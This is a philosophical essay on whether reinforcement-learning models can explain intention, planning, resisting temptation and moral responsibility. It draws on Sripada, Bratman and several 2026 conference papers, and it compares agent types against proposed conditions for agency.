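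Sripada's valuationist model explains long projects without giving intentions much of a role. At each decision, the agent consults its values and chooses what to do now. A project lasts because the agent keeps valuing the same course most highly. Suppose the agent at the fork goes left and could still turn back from passage L. At the fork, left was worth 9 and the water route 7.2, a difference of 1.8. In L, the cheese is one step away and worth 10, while going back for the water is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 = 6.48, so the difference is now 3.52. The agent carries on as if it had committed to the cheese, although it has stored no decision. In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, Sripada defends the related claim that people compare options on a single scale of value, against critics who think that some processes produce action without using value and that different psychological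 systems don't share a scale.

Two papers from a 2026 conference apply reinforcement learning to this dispute and reach opposite conclusions. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. By this definition, an agent that only looks up values never plans. Bratman claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it moves us from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The paper uses its definition to argue against these claims. If planning is simulation, it is a form of deliberation, so an intention can't both end deliberation and come before planning. Simulation also evaluates ends and means together. For example, someone deciding whether to get a drink can consider, in the same process, how to move their arm to pick it up.

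The paper's evidence is that people's first choices in multi-stage tasks reflect how likely each choice is to lead to each later stage and what they can gain there. Sophisticated habits can produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence for simulation than it appears. The argument against Bratman also depends partly on what "planning" means. A person could simulate the weekend on Thursday, settle on pasta, and then on Friday simulate only trips to the shop. Both are planning in the paper's sense, but Friday's starts from a decision already made, and this is what Bratman wanted to explain.

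*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* argues that models like Sripada's can't explain how people resist temptation. For example, someone may have to complete a burdensome task before Friday. They could put it off on any day from Monday to Thursday, but each delay increases the risk that something will prevent them from doing it. People can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it.

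An agent that discounts hyperbolically shows why this is difficult. Suppose doing the task brings a loss of 10 that day and a reward of 150 on Friday. Each night from Monday on, there is a 10% chance that the task will become impossible. The agent divides each gain or loss by one plus the number of days until it comes.

| Day of the decision | Value of the earlier option | Value of waiting one more day | Preference |
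|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Monday: 20 | Tuesday: 19.5 | Monday |
| Monday | Monday: 20 | Tuesday: 22.5 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Tuesday: 27.5 | Wednesday: 29.25 | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | Wednesday: 40 | Thursday: 40.5 | Thursday |

On Sunday the agent prefers to do the task on Monday, but as each day arrives it prefers to wait. It leaves the task until Thursday, when there is a 27% chance that the task has become impossible. Even if the agent realised on Monday that it would keep putting the task off, waiting would still be worth slightly more to it than acting that day (20.05 against 20). The agent would get the task done if it formed an intention on Sunday that resisted reconsideration. An agent with a constant discount factor wouldn't have this conflict, because the passing of time alone wouldn't reverse its preference between two days.

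The paper considers three replies and rejects them all. The first is that people's choices reveal their true preferences, so anyone who does the task on Monday didn't find it so burdensome after all. But this makes resisting a temptation look the same as not feeling one. The second is that the agent might take the growing risk into account and adopt a higher-level policy of acting early. But the values in the table already include the risk, and waiting still has the higher value. The third is that the agent might simulate doing the task early and use a successor representation to store the steps as a single unit. That could make the steps easier to carry out, but it doesn't explain why the agent would start when waiting looks better. The paper's main objection is that these models make every decision about the present moment and use memory only to supply facts and values, whereas a person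 also needs to remember and stick to what they decided.

A defender could also include the decision in the agent's state. If breaking resolutions has tended to turn out badly, the agent could learn a lower value for waiting when it has made a resolution than when it hasn't. It could then do the task on Monday using only stored values. However, the part of its state that records the resolution would play much of the role that intention plays in Bratman's account. So the paper gives a good reason to think that an agent like this needs some lasting record of its decisions, but not that reinforcement learning couldn't use one. An agent with a plain table of values and no such record would have to rely on those values staying the same.

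*Beyond Deliberation* (2026), from the same conference, combines the two views. It describes someone who chose a career and finds months later that the plan no longer motivates her, although she has neither reconsidered it nor learned anything decisive. The paper suggests that replaying old experiences can change the value of an intention held in memory. A Dyna agent similarly retrains its values between choices. But the paper also argues that an intention rules out conflicting options before the agent works out their value, which a system that responded only to value could not do, because the agent might value an excluded option highly.

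Sripada also argues, in a 2026 talk, that no reinforcement-learning agent can be truly morally responsible for what it does. Suppose an agent's reward function favours cheese over grapes. It might choose grapes by accident or through ignorance, but if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because the reward function sets the standard for its learning and isn't itself learned. The same would be true of an agent whose rewards favoured harming people, so Sripada concludes that blaming it would be inappropriate. Adding randomness would only make the agent less predictable, and learning the reward function would require a higher-level reward function that was itself fixed. If people are also reinforcement learners, which Sripada treats as an open question, they aren't responsible either. The argument is persuasive for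 agents that take their reward signal as final, but it applies less clearly to people, who can come to think that something rewarding isn't worth having. It also assumes that responsibility requires being able to choose otherwise knowingly and without error. Someone who thinks people can be blamed for acting on bad aims, wherever those aims came from, would reject this assumption.

### Conditions for a value function to ground agency

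Philosophers and psychologists have proposed four main conditions that a system might have to meet before its learned values could make it an agent in more than a minimal sense.

The most basic requirement is sensitivity to error. Newen and Starzak require that a believer adjust its information in response to new evidence, and Dung adopts this as part of acting for reasons. Most theories of representation also include a weaker requirement, that a state can be wrong. A frozen table meets only the weaker one, because the 9 in it becomes false when the cheese disappears but nothing in the agent responds.

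Learning is another condition. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agents must control what they do, and that this control is their own only if they acquired it by learning. His example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program learns what the arrows mean because it is rewarded for blocking attacks. As it learns, control passes from the designers to the program, although it has no representation of reasons or intentions. This argument requires the agent to have learned, but not to go on learning. Butlin likewise thinks that a frozen agent can still act, because past learning explains its behaviour. Continued learning matters more to Kenton and colleagues, who ask whether a system's policy would change if its actions had different effects. If the attacker swapped the meanings of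 the arrows, a program that had stopped learning would keep moving the wrong way.

Dickinson and Balleine's definition of goal-directed action requires a response to changed outcomes, and so does the higher of Dung's two levels of goal-directedness. The last condition is that information gathered in pursuing one goal can be used for another. Dung requires this for belief, again following Newen and Starzak, but Butlin doesn't require it for minimal agency.

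| Agent | Corrects errors | Keeps learning | Responds to a changed outcome | Can use its information for a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of values, still learning | Yes, with experience | Yes | No | No |
| Table of values, frozen | No | No | No | No |
| Successor representation, still learning | Yes, with experience | Yes | To new rewards, but not to new routes | Partly, because its predictions assume its old behaviour |
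| Forward search with a model that is still learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it receives the new rewards |
| Sokoban network with frozen weights | Within a level, when a route turns out to be blocked | No | To a new wall, but not to a hidden change in a target's worth | No, apart from new arrangements of boxes and targets |

An agent can meet one condition without meeting another. The table can't plan no matter how long it learns, whereas the Sokoban network can replan without further learning. Only the agent with forward search meets all four conditions, and on Dung's account even that agent may not act for reasons, because it can't reflect on them.

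It also matters whether we apply the conditions to a single act or to a whole agent. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after its pellets have gone bad fails the test of changed outcomes for that action, but it might pass with a lever it has pressed less often. A person who drives to their old office by mistake also fails the test, but is obviously still an agent. An occasional failure shows only that rats and people sometimes act from habit. But the system with the table of values always chooses in the same way, so it has no other method to use when the cheese goes bad.
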